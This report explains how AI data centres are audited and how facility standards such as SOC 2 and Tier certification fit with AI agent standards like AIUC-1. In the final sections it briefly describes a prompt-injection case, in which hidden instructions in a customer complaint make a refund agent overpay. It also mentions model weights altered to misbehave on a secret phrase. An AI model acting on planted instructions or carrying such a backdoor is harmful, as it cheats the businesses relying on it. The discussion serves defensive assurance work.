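On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving UPS batteries to the basement from a room that also held servers. Donnellan and colleagues record that a battery went into thermal runaway, in which the heat from a failing cell makes the cell fail faster and can set off its neighbours. The fire injured staff and disrupted hundreds of government systems, including emergency services. It also destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data, most of it in G-Drive, an online store for officials' documents that had no backup at another site.

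Two months later, a cooling failure stopped trading at CME, the American exchange group whose markets set prices for oil, grain and share-index futures around the world. CME's computers were in a data centre near Chicago owned by the operator CyrusOne. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the chillers failed after a procedural error during cooling-system maintenance, and the outage lasted 11 hours. That alone would have put the site's uptime below 99.9% for the year. CyrusOne traced the error to staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather.

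The table gives a judgement on what an examiner would probably have found before each failure. It does not describe certificates that either site held.

| Examination | Daejeon fire | CME cooling failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tier III design or building | Probably nothing, since Tier III does not require separate compartments | Probably nothing, since the mistake came later, during maintenance |
| Tier IV design or building | Duplicate systems exposed to the same fire | Any break in cooling after a single equipment fault, but not the mistake itself |
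| Uptime Institute operations | Perhaps a poor procedure for disconnecting batteries | The best chance, if assessors checked how staff prepared for winter |
| ANSI/TIA-942 or ISO/IEC 22237 | Perhaps the batteries beside the servers, since both cover fire | Probably nothing about the procedure |
| DCE 9000, once final | Little, unless the contractor who moved the batteries was certified | Little |
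| BSI mark | Perhaps the missing backup, under a business continuity module | Perhaps a weak plan for switching sites, under the same module |

At Daejeon, better walls might have saved most of the servers, but data was lost permanently because there was only one copy. An examiner of power and cooling has no reason to ask about copies. An audit under ISO/IEC 27001 is the place to check them, since the standard includes a control on backups. AI developers have the same problem with checkpoints. A training run that saves every 19 minutes to storage in the same building could lose months of work in one fire. The developer needs at least an occasional copy elsewhere, despite the added risk of theft.

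The CME failure is harder to prevent by certification. A cold-weather procedure existed, and an assessor who read it could have approved it. An assessor can judge whether staff would follow the procedure in freezing weather only by watching them work or by checking records from the previous winter.

CME also had a backup site near New York. It did not switch over at first because it expected the cooling to return soon, but the outage continued. A certificate for the Chicago building would not have covered that decision, which was CME's to make as the tenant. A company that serves a model from two sites can decide in advance how many minutes of failure trigger the switch and who may order it. A developer in the middle of a training run can rarely switch sites, because few companies keep a second cluster of that size idle.

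## How an AI data centre is audited

An auditor does not have time to check everything in an AI data centre, so the quality of an audit depends on what the auditor chooses to examine, how closely and by which rules.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a model developer is about to rent a site with 10,000 servers and worries about firmware, because an intruder who replaces a server's firmware may control the machine for years. The operator says that only twelve named administrators can change firmware and that every server runs an approved version. The developer wants an outsider to check both claims.

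The auditor first has to turn the operator's statements into claims specific enough to test. For example, "Our firmware is secure" is too vague, so the auditor might replace it with "Every server in use on 1 March runs a firmware version on the approved list."

Next, the auditor and the operator agree on the boundary, a list of the buildings, networks, people and outside firms that the audit will cover. It should include the twelve administrators, the manufacturer's engineers who log in remotely to fix faults, and the workshop that repairs and returns broken servers. An operator could leave out the workshop and still get a favourable opinion.

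They also choose the standard. General security standards have little detail on firmware, so the operator may have to write its own control, or the developer can copy requirements from ETSI's specification into the contract. They should settle the pass marks before any testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for examining the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

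The operator then gives the auditor, as evidence, an inventory of servers, a list of administrator accounts and a log of firmware changes. The auditor compares the inventory with purchase records and with the servers seen on a walk through the halls, because a server missing from the inventory can't be in a sample drawn from it.

The site has only twelve named administrators, so the auditor checks all of their accounts. The auditor also picks 300 servers at random and finds four with outdated firmware. That suggests about 130 across the site, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 340. All four had recently come back from the repair workshop, and nobody had checked their firmware before returning them to service.

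The auditor shows the operator a draft of this finding. Brundage and colleagues would let the operator correct factual errors and would keep its reply in the record, so that readers can see what it disputed. The operator updates the four servers, searches for others like them and adds a firmware check to the repair procedure. A month later the auditor tests a new sample of repaired servers, because retesting the original four would show only that the operator had fixed those.

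Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. If the fault was serious enough to break one of the agreed requirements, the auditor should qualify the opinion, which means it is favourable except for that point. Otherwise the opinion can be clean, with the four servers listed among the results. At renewal, the next auditor should start with the repair workshop.

### How large a sample has to be

If 1% of the 10,000 servers are misconfigured, a server picked at random has a 99% chance of being fine. The chance that all 300 servers in a sample are fine is

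0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample therefore includes at least one misconfigured server about 95% of the time. Rarer faults are much harder to find.

| Misconfigured servers out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

An intruder may need only one server, which a sample could miss. Where software can check all 10,000 machines at a site, the auditor should use it, and sample only for checks that people must do by hand, such as opening a server.

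The sample also has to be random. If the operator picks the 300 servers, it can avoid the bad ones, and an auditor who checks only three convenient rows of racks will miss a faulty batch in another row.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and insurers' surveys

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and only licensed accountants can sign the auditor's opinion. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many reports cover only some of these.

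In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls as of a single day. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform the non-profit uses to test AI models. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, found the security controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and signed the report on 16 December. The auditor gave no opinion on whether staff had followed the controls.

In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The US arm of OVHcloud, a cloud company that builds its own data centres, publishes the result of such an examination as a SOC 3 report, a short version for general readers that leaves out the individual tests. The auditor found that the controls were effective throughout 2025 and signed the report on 20 March 2026.

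The examination covered availability, but the auditor measured the controls against OVHcloud's own promises. These range from 99.0% uptime for dedicated servers to 99.95% for its hosted private cloud. A promise of 99.0% allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year, so three days of outages in a year would be consistent with the auditor's favourable opinion.

A SOC 2 report has no official expiry date, but buyers usually want one whose audit period ended within the past year. The operator may cover the gap since then with a bridge letter, its own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed. Google Cloud issues these letters for SOC 2 but not for SOC 3, according to its *SOC 3* page.

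Sellers often call SOC 2 a certification, but Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that it isn't one. CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, lists SOC 2 beside three ISO standards under "Compliance certification status by product" on its compliance page, *Trust Center*. A customer should check that the list includes the product it is renting, then ask for the full SOC 2 report, which CoreWeave supplies on request.

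The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on subjects such as AI governance, data poisoning and the management of training data. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Points of focus are prompts, and *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), a guide by the accounting firm Moss Adams, explains that a company's controls need not address every one. Unless that changes, a report from 2028 could still leave out data poisoning. In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that the AICPA is also consulting on new criteria for how companies describe their systems.

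For ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor works for a certification body, and a national accreditor checks that body. *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), a notice from the British accreditor UKAS, gave certification bodies until 31 July 2025 to adopt the latest rules for their own work. The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents and decides whether the organisation is ready for Stage 2, which is longer and normally takes place on site. According to ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*, Stage 2 usually follows six to eight weeks later, and the security programme should have been running for at least three months by then.

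Certifiers calculate the length of an audit with a formula based mainly on the number of people in the programme, then adjust it for complexity. This may suit AI data centres badly. Unless the certifier makes a large adjustment, a site with 10,000 servers and 60 staff could get a shorter audit than an office with 600 staff and no servers.

An auditor records any failure to meet the standard as a nonconformity. The Cloud Security Alliance says organisations must then produce a plan to correct the problem and evidence that they have done so, or risk losing the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, according to BSI's *How to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001*. The certifier TÜV UK describes surveillance audits in the second and third years and a full recertification after that.

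In an insurer's engineering survey, an engineer walks round the site to assess what could burn, flood or break, checking the walls between halls, the sprinklers and their water supply, the battery rooms, the transformers and the maintenance records. The engineer estimates the largest plausible loss and lists improvements in order of importance. The underwriter may make some of these a condition of cover. A good survey can give a tenant more information about fire risk than a SOC 2 report, but it belongs to the insurer, so the tenant may have to negotiate for a copy.

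| Examination | What the examiner looks at | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one day | No formal limit, but it ages quickly and most buyers soon want a Type 2 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design, and whether the controls worked over a period | No formal limit. Buyers usually expect a new one each year |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The programme for managing security, and a sample of its controls | Three years, with annual surveillance |
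| Insurer's engineering survey | Physical hazards, protection and maintenance | Until the next survey or a major change. Insurers often survey large sites yearly |

### How a report treats suppliers

Most operators depend on other companies for part of the service. Under SOC 2, the operator's management chooses between two ways of reporting on those companies, as Blanco-Best (2022) explained in a written statement to the US Department of Labor.

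With the carve-out method, the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. The report names the service and lists the kinds of controls the supplier is supposed to have. With the inclusive method, the supplier describes its own controls and the auditor tests them along with the operator's. The audit firm Schellman says companies carve a supplier out if they can't be sure of its full cooperation. A large landlord with hundreds of tenants has little reason to let each tenant's auditor in, so buyers will probably see the carve-out method more often.

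The audit in METR's report did not cover Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and the auditor's favourable opinion assumes that Amazon's controls work. METR reviews Amazon's own audit reports at least once a year. METR can't declare physical security "not applicable" just because Amazon owns the buildings. Moss Adams notes that a criterion still applies even if a supplier does all the work, so the company has to explain how the supplier meets it.

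OVHcloud's US arm has data centres in Virginia and Oregon, and also uses one in Canada that belongs to its parent group. The auditor excluded a supplier of data-centre hosting, apparently the parent, but some of the gateways through which administrators reach the company's systems run in the Canadian building. Security there could therefore matter even to a customer whose servers are in Virginia, because an intruder could be close to those gateways.

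When an audit report carves out a supplier, the buyer also needs the supplier's own report, and the two must cover the same dates and buildings. If the chip owner's report covers January to December but the landlord's ends in June, the buyer has no evidence about physical access to the servers from July to December. The landlord's report may also cover a different building in the same city.

Customers are responsible for some controls. OVHcloud, for example, makes them solely responsible for backing up their data. A developer who stores checkpoints there and assumes that an auditor's favourable opinion on availability covers backups could lose a training run.

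### Test methods and their blind spots

To check configurations, the auditor exports the settings of every server and compares them with the rules, such as a requirement that remote administrator login be off. This is cheap and can cover the whole site. However, it only shows the settings at the time of the export, so an operator could correct them the night before and change them back afterwards. A compromised server may also report false settings.

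**Sampling access records.** To find firmware changes that nobody approved, an auditor has to start with the changes on the machines and look for an approval for each. An auditor who instead starts with 60 approved requests and checks that each led to a change will never find the unapproved ones. Neither method will expose an administrator who had permission and misused it.

To check a server's firmware, the auditor reads it and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hash matches the one the manufacturer published, the firmware is the version the manufacturer released. That version may still contain a flaw, and some manufacturers don't publish hashes for every part. An infected controller may also return a clean copy when the auditor requests its firmware. Reading the memory chip directly avoids this problem, but a technician has to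 take the server out of service.

**Remote attestation** uses a server's own hardware to provide evidence of what firmware and software it loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip at the factory. As the server starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware and software that load. The auditor's computer sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced the answer, and the fresh number stops an intruder from replaying an old answer. The auditor then compares the hashes with the approved list.

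Software can repeat this test for every server each day, so it is probably the most useful test for a large site. It reveals little about what happened after the server started or about flaws in approved software, and it depends on the manufacturer having kept the keys safe. Belfield describes a related proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a training run that its owner hasn't declared. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

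A laboratory has to dismantle hardware to check it for physical tampering. Brundage and colleagues include destructive tests of sample hardware at their highest level. If an accelerator costs $30,000, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million before the laboratory's fees, so few operators will agree to a sample that large.

**Authorised intrusion tests.** The operator hires skilled hackers to break in under agreed rules. If they reach the management plane, the operator can close the route they used, but a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get in during those weeks. Operators often put live training clusters and cooling controls off limits, because a mistake could stop the site. The developer should ask for the list of exclusions, since real attackers won't be bound by it. For some tests, a spare rack with the same equipment is a reasonable substitute.

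**Inspection during construction.** An inspector can photograph cable routes, check the seals on deliveries and compare the open walls with the drawings. If inspections are monthly, a contractor has about thirty days between visits in which they could add something and cover it up. Operators worried about foreign intelligence services may therefore want an inspector on site every day, at least while crews build the most sensitive rooms.

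Before the computers arrive, engineers test the power and cooling systems under full load. They connect load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. They cut the grid supply and check whether the batteries carry the load until the generators start. Then they switch off a pump or a chiller and measure how fast the halls warm up.

Testing a data centre with 100 megawatts of load for four hours before it opens uses about $32,000 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. After opening, with 50,000 accelerators rented out at $2 an hour each, every hour of interruption costs $100,000, so operators are reluctant to repeat the full test. Ordinary load banks, the heaters used in the test, draw steady power. In a training run, thousands of accelerators can start and pause together, and the sudden swings in power may disrupt equipment that passed the load-bank test.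 Engineers should therefore test again with real training jobs as the first halls fill up.

### Levels of assurance

Buyers need a way to compare these methods, which produce very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how sure an auditor can be of the findings rather than how secure the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that security is poor. The levels are for audits of whole AI companies, so the last column of the table gives a judgement of the nearest equivalent at a data centre.

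| Level | Time and estimated cost | How far auditors trust the company | Nearest equivalent at a facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | They take most of its statements at face value | Reading documents and a guided tour |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | They gather direct evidence but assume no active deception | Choosing their own samples of servers and records |
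| AAL-3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | They can examine anything and monitor continuously | Live feeds of access and firmware records |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | They assume that the company may be trying to cheat | Attestation of all hardware, destructive tests and surprise inspections |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues stress. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

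Grading audits by how much confidence they provide also works well for facilities, although the tests of AI models, such as those for dangerous abilities, don't apply. A SOC 2 Type 2 examination resembles AAL-2, since the auditor tests samples but isn't equipped to uncover an elaborate fraud. An operator worried about foreign intelligence services needs some of the AAL-4 methods even if it trusts its own management, because an intruder may be feeding false evidence to both the operator and the auditor.

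Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part. An auditor might examine a well-run public service but miss that the storage holding the model weights is exposed. A data centre operator might show the auditor its newest hall and leave an older one out of the audit's scope, even though both share a management network.

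Their access rules apply to AI data centres with little change. Auditors should be free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, and should count it against the company if it refuses access without a good reason. Under this rule, an operator that wouldn't let auditors into the repair workshop could not get a clean opinion on firmware.

### When the operator pays the auditor

An auditor who relies on an operator for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an extreme allegation by an anonymous whistleblower, who accused Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for audits, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarities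 between reports to standard industry templates.

The accountancy profession relies partly on peer review, in which accountants check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* told reviewers to watch for problems as firms take on more SOC 2 work. CertPro, a compliance company, reported that the AICPA planned to widen its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026. This may discourage the worst firms, but reviewers look at a selection of past reports, so a buyer may have relied on a bad one long before anyone notices.

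Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules on independence. The lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and the fee must not depend on the result. Audit firms should keep audits apart from consulting and should not depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which could be hard to meet with so few leading AI developers. The limit should be easier to meet for data centre audits, because many firms can examine doors, generators and ordinary networks. Far fewer people understand accelerator firmware, and some of them work for the manufacturers.

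These rules reduce the pressure on auditors, but the operator still pays them. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, customers and funds run by regulators. They favour research over any one model because there is little evidence about which works, though they call insurers "natural principals" for auditors. Two of the paper's contributors, Trout and Dattani, are affiliated with AIUC, which would benefit if insurers took that role. An insurer also has little reason to pay for tests of risks that its policy excludes.

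In a more modest model, project lenders commonly choose the independent engineer and agree on the scope of the work, while the borrower pays. A large tenant could ask for the same terms, with the auditor reporting to the tenant and the operator at the same time. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by 31 December could also have let someone else choose the auditors, but the accord doesn't require it.

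### When the evidence is too secret to share

An auditor needs network maps, firewall rules and lists of unrepaired faults, all of which a thief would also want. An audit firm that holds these documents for ten clients could become a better target than any one of them. Operators also worry that an auditor they share with competitors will pass on their ideas.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several remedies from company takeovers, where buyers must examine a rival's secrets before the deal is final. Auditors can work in a clean room, an isolated place or computer system from which they can't remove documents. The operator can also divide the work so that the auditors who see the network map never see the guards' schedule. The lead auditor then needs enough access to both to notice gaps, such as an unguarded door beside a cabinet that the network team assumed was safe.

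Technology can help auditors answer narrower questions. For example, remote attestation lets an auditor confirm which software started on a server without seeing the model weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a testing method that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems outside normal service.

One proposal is to give the full report to the board and some regulators, and to publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A lender could get a version that includes the audit's boundary, the tests, the number of failures and the repair dates, but no addresses or diagrams. The lender would still have to trust the auditor's judgement on whatever the operator removed, so secrecy makes the choice of auditor more important.

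### When hardware changes every month

The evidence in a yearly audit report can be more than a year old before the next report comes out. OVHcloud's latest report covers 2025, and if the next one also comes out in March, a customer who signs a contract in February 2027 will have evidence that is at least 13 months old. AI data centres change a lot in that time. If an operator replaces 2% of its servers each month, about 22% of the servers in place after a year weren't there at the start, and firmware updates may have changed the rest.

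Brundage and colleagues would check things more often the faster they change. At a data centre, an auditor could review staff vetting and emergency procedures once a year, and return sooner if the operator opens a data hall, changes its management software or gives a new supplier remote access. Attestation software could check firmware every day. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse if they no longer held.

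The hard part is deciding which changes matter. Parts fail daily in a large site, so an audit after every replacement would mean auditing continuously, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has no agreed threshold. An operator and its customers could start with a simple rule that the operator must notify the auditor if more than 0.1% of servers fail attestation for over 24 hours. At a site with 10,000 servers, the operator would have to notify the auditor once 11 servers had been failing for that long.

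Continuous checks also create new weaknesses. The operator usually runs the system that collects the results, so the auditor needs signed records that the operator can't edit. An intruder could also get in through the connection to the auditor. A device that lets data travel in only one direction would block that route, but on an isolated network it would also be another way for data to leave, so the auditor would have to include it in the next inspection.

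## How data-centre standards fit with standards for AI applications

A company that buys an AI agent will probably never see an audit report on the data centre where the agent runs. The seller is more likely to show the buyer a certificate for the agent or for how it manages AI. Four sets of requirements matter most for AI applications in late 2026, and each leaves much of the data centre for others to cover.

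| | What it examines | Status in December 2026 | What it assumes about the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent system | In use, with a 12-month certificate | The company has checked its model suppliers and recorded where processing takes place |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | In force, with a three-year certificate | The organisation has documented its computing resources and agreed responsibilities with suppliers |
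| AI Controls Matrix | Each party from the cloud company to the customer | Published, voluntary | The hosting company has had its own security audit |
| NIST's overlays for AI systems | AI systems in five kinds of use | An outline of the first overlay, no full draft | The organisation already meets the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B |

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent, including the tools it can use and the data it can reach. The July 2026 edition appears in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. That edition has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2). The society requirements deal with misuse for cyberattacks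 and weapons of mass destruction.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls a company should have and others it may add. Some whole requirements are optional, including human review of risky answers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that an internal agent with limited access to data must meet fewer requirements than one that deals with the public.

Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs and make it misuse its tools. They also look for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the agent's job and other risks specific to its use. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, says the automated test library has more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack.

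AIUC runs the technical tests itself and accredits audit firms to examine the applicant's policies, settings and records. It issues the certificate after reviewing the firms' work. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes Schellman as the first authorised assessor. BSI offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba reports that it has provisional accreditation (*AIUC-1 Certification Services*).

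According to Schellman, most companies finish certification in four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the company find and fix its gaps, then tests the agent, and the audit comes last. The certificate lasts a year as long as the quarterly tests continue. Mindgard found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer whose contract depends on the certificate should ask what would happen in that case.

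A certified company can then buy insurance for its agent. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a licensed partner issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, which may be higher if claims are low.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests AI agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too. That is true, but AIUC has less at stake than an insurer, because after a claim it would lose some commission rather than have to pay the claim.

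### What AIUC-1 leaves to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

The July edition of AIUC-1 largely leaves general security to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. It has no requirements on guards, locks, power, cooling, fire protection, backups or uptime. There is some overlap, since AIUC-1 requires encryption of traffic, logs of the agent's activity and quarterly reviews of who has access.

However, none of the 51 requirements is to hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A start-up could therefore have a certified agent without any outsider ever having examined its backups or its hosting company. A buyer has to ask for the report or certificate separately.

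AIUC-1 is only weakly linked to the data centre. Companies must check their model suppliers, but the requirement does not mention computing suppliers. CompliancePoint's summary, apparently of an earlier edition, includes criteria for choosing a cloud provider, but the July edition calls only for documentation of how the company protects stored data. AIUC-1 requires plans for security breaches, harmful answers and invented answers that cost customers money, but not for outages.

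A move to another data centre could also go unnoticed. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a bank reassess an agent when its hosting changes. But AIUC-1's list of changes that need approval covers new models, prompts, guardrails and workflows, and other material changes such as a 10% shift in test performance. A model moved to a less secure data centre would normally give the same answers, so the move would not affect its test scores.

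AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it could close these gaps quickly. For example, the January 2026 revision added a large set of controls for voice agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. Nexurion, a compliance firm, counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. The firm stresses that the certificate covers an organisation's management system (its policies, roles and procedures), not any particular model or product. The certificate follows the same three-year cycle as one for ISO/IEC 27001.

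ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to document the computing resources its AI systems use and to divide responsibilities clearly with its suppliers, both of which an auditor can check from documents. The consultancy StackAware says the standard does not require an audit of physical controls and the whole audit can be done remotely. A certified company may therefore have an accurate record of which data centre it rents even if neither it nor its auditor has ever visited.

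Schellman recommends ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation and AIUC-1 for its riskiest agents. This combination makes sense for AI applications, but neither certificate provides evidence about the data centre's generators or management plane.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers more of the chain from data centres to AI applications. It has nearly 250 control objectives in 18 areas, one of which is data-centre security. The Alliance publishes separate audit guides for different parties, so auditors can check the same control differently depending on the party.

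For the control on independent assessments, for example, the Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors different instructions depending on the organisation's role. At a company that develops models, the auditor should obtain reports such as SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 and confirm that they cover the training environment. At a company that builds applications, the auditor should confirm that the hosting environment has had a separate cloud security audit. At a customer, the auditor should make sure the organisation does not rely solely on its suppliers' audits.

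These instructions connect the application to the facility more directly than anything in AIUC-1, but they are still fairly loose. An auditor can confirm that a cloud company has a SOC 2 report without checking whether the report covers the right building or any accelerators.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST's overlays are at a much earlier stage. The project began as COSAiS, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records that the name changed on 20 October 2026, following the president's executive order on the term "super intelligence". The overlays will be voluntary and are planned for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

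In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will need repair. NIST planned to release a full public draft by mid-year and final versions of the whole series in 2027. As of early December, the draft does not appear to have come out.

In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation already meets the moderate baseline in SP 800-53B, although it may revisit this. The outline may also include an enhancement to a control without the control itself, because NIST assumes that the underlying computer system already has that control. One such enhancement could be an alarm for changes in temperature and humidity. The basic control is to keep both within safe limits. At a rented site that is the landlord's job, so a company using the overlay needs the landlord's evidence to show that NIST's assumption is correct.

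The moderate baseline may also be too low for a site that trains the most advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high baseline for such a site.

### A certified agent on rented accelerators

Suppose an online retailer buys a customer-service agent that can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200. The agent's maker holds an AIUC-1 certificate and runs the model on accelerators rented from a cloud company. The cloud company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security and rents its data hall from a landlord whose finished building holds a Tier III certificate. Every company in the chain has passed an examination, but the examinations do not cover every failure.

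| Failure | Standard that covers it | Who holds the evidence | Has anyone certified or examined it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper hides instructions in a complaint, and the agent pays refunds it shouldn't | AIUC-1 | The agent's maker and AIUC | Yes, for the agent as tested |
| Another customer of the cloud company reads shoppers' data left in an accelerator's memory | ETSI's TS 104 033, and SOC 2 if the cloud company's controls include it | The cloud company | Only if the SOC 2 auditor tested how customers share accelerators |
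| An intruder replaces the model's weights | Only optional controls in AIUC-1 and a recommendation in TS 104 033 address it directly | The maker knows what the weights should be, and the cloud company has the storage logs | No |
| A cooling failure stops the accelerators | Tier III or ANSI/TIA-942 | The landlord | The building's cooling, but not the agent's uptime |

AIUC-1 handles the malicious prompt better than the other failures. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The agent's maker shows which tools the agent may use, its payment limits and the records of its past actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The retailer should check that the tests included its refund tool, because the maker decides which agent and tools to submit for certification.

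The word "tenant" can cause confusion about leaks because it can mean a customer of the agent's maker or a customer of the cloud company. AIUC-1 requires the maker to keep its own customers apart, so that the retailer's data does not reach a rival shop that uses the same agent. But the maker can't see the cloud company's other tenants, who may have nothing to do with the agent. The software company Neuroscale, for example, leaves isolation between virtual machines out of its SOC 2 audit and relies on Amazon Web Services' reports for it.

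Nobody in the example has certified that the weights are the right ones, and neither AIUC-1 nor ETSI requires anyone to check. The cloud company's SOC 2 report may cover who can open the storage, but the company doesn't know what the weights file should contain. AIUC's quarterly tests might reveal a crude change after about six weeks on average, but they would probably miss a model altered to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase.

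A fairly simple remedy is for the maker to give the cloud company a signed hash of the approved weights, and for the servers to compare it with the stored file's hash each time they load the model. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a two-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes, or less if several machines share the work. The check would not detect a change made in memory after loading, and it could slow recovery from an outage. For an agent that handles money, the delay is probably worth accepting.

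The Tier III certificate is useful evidence about the cooling, but the retailer mainly cares whether the agent answers. Suppose the building works 99.98% of the time, the rented accelerators 99.5% and the maker's software 99.9%. If their outages never overlap, the agent works for about

0.9998 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.38%

of the time. That allows 54 hours of downtime a year, compared with less than two hours for the building alone. All three companies could keep their promises while the retailer suffered more than two days of outages. A second site would help, but AIUC-1 does not require the maker to have one.

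### One standard, mappings or reliance on the facility's report

A single standard covering everything from the chillers to the agent could prevent gaps like the one over the weights, because its writers could make one party responsible for each failure. Buyers would also have only one document to read. This might work well for a company that owns its data centre, trains its models and sells its own agents.

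A combined standard would be awkward for the maker of the retailer's agent. The maker could lose its certificate because of a bad pump that it can't order the landlord to replace. Few audit firms understand both switchgear and malicious prompts. AI applications and data centres also change at different speeds. AIUC revises its requirements every quarter, while TIA expects its addendum for AI data centres in mid-2027 and a building's electrical layout may last for decades. The AI Controls Matrix comes closest to a combined standard, but the Cloud Security Alliance still needed to write separate audit guides for it.

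Schellman suggests that companies without the resources for ISO/IEC 42001 add AI controls to their existing SOC 2 examination. This avoids a second audit, but if the SOC 2 report excludes the hosting company's controls, it still doesn't cover the data centre.

Published mappings list which requirements in separate standards correspond, mainly to save companies repeated work. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, for example, holds AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. If all three examiners want to see who has access to a system, a mapping lets the company prepare the evidence once. CompliancePoint cites mappings from AIUC-1 to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's general framework for AI risk and the EU's AI Act, none of which is a data-centre standard.

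Mapping standards to each other can hide large differences in protection behind similar wording. Control SC-7(10), on preventing data from leaving a system, appears in both NIST's outline and the draft SL5 standard. The SL5 draft requires a limit built into hardware, while NIST's outline proposes only extra explanation of the existing control. A mapping would treat the two as an exact match because they share a number. It would also match the optional weight checks in AIUC-1 and ETSI, which could make an uncovered failure appear to be covered by two standards.

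The cheapest arrangement is for the application's auditor to rely on the facility's audit report. If 200 agent makers use one site and each sends an auditor for three days a year, the operator has to escort auditors for 600 days. One thorough examination, shared with all 200, would cost far less and disturb the site less. It also lets each auditor stay within their own field. Companies already work this way when they carve suppliers out of their SOC 2 reports.

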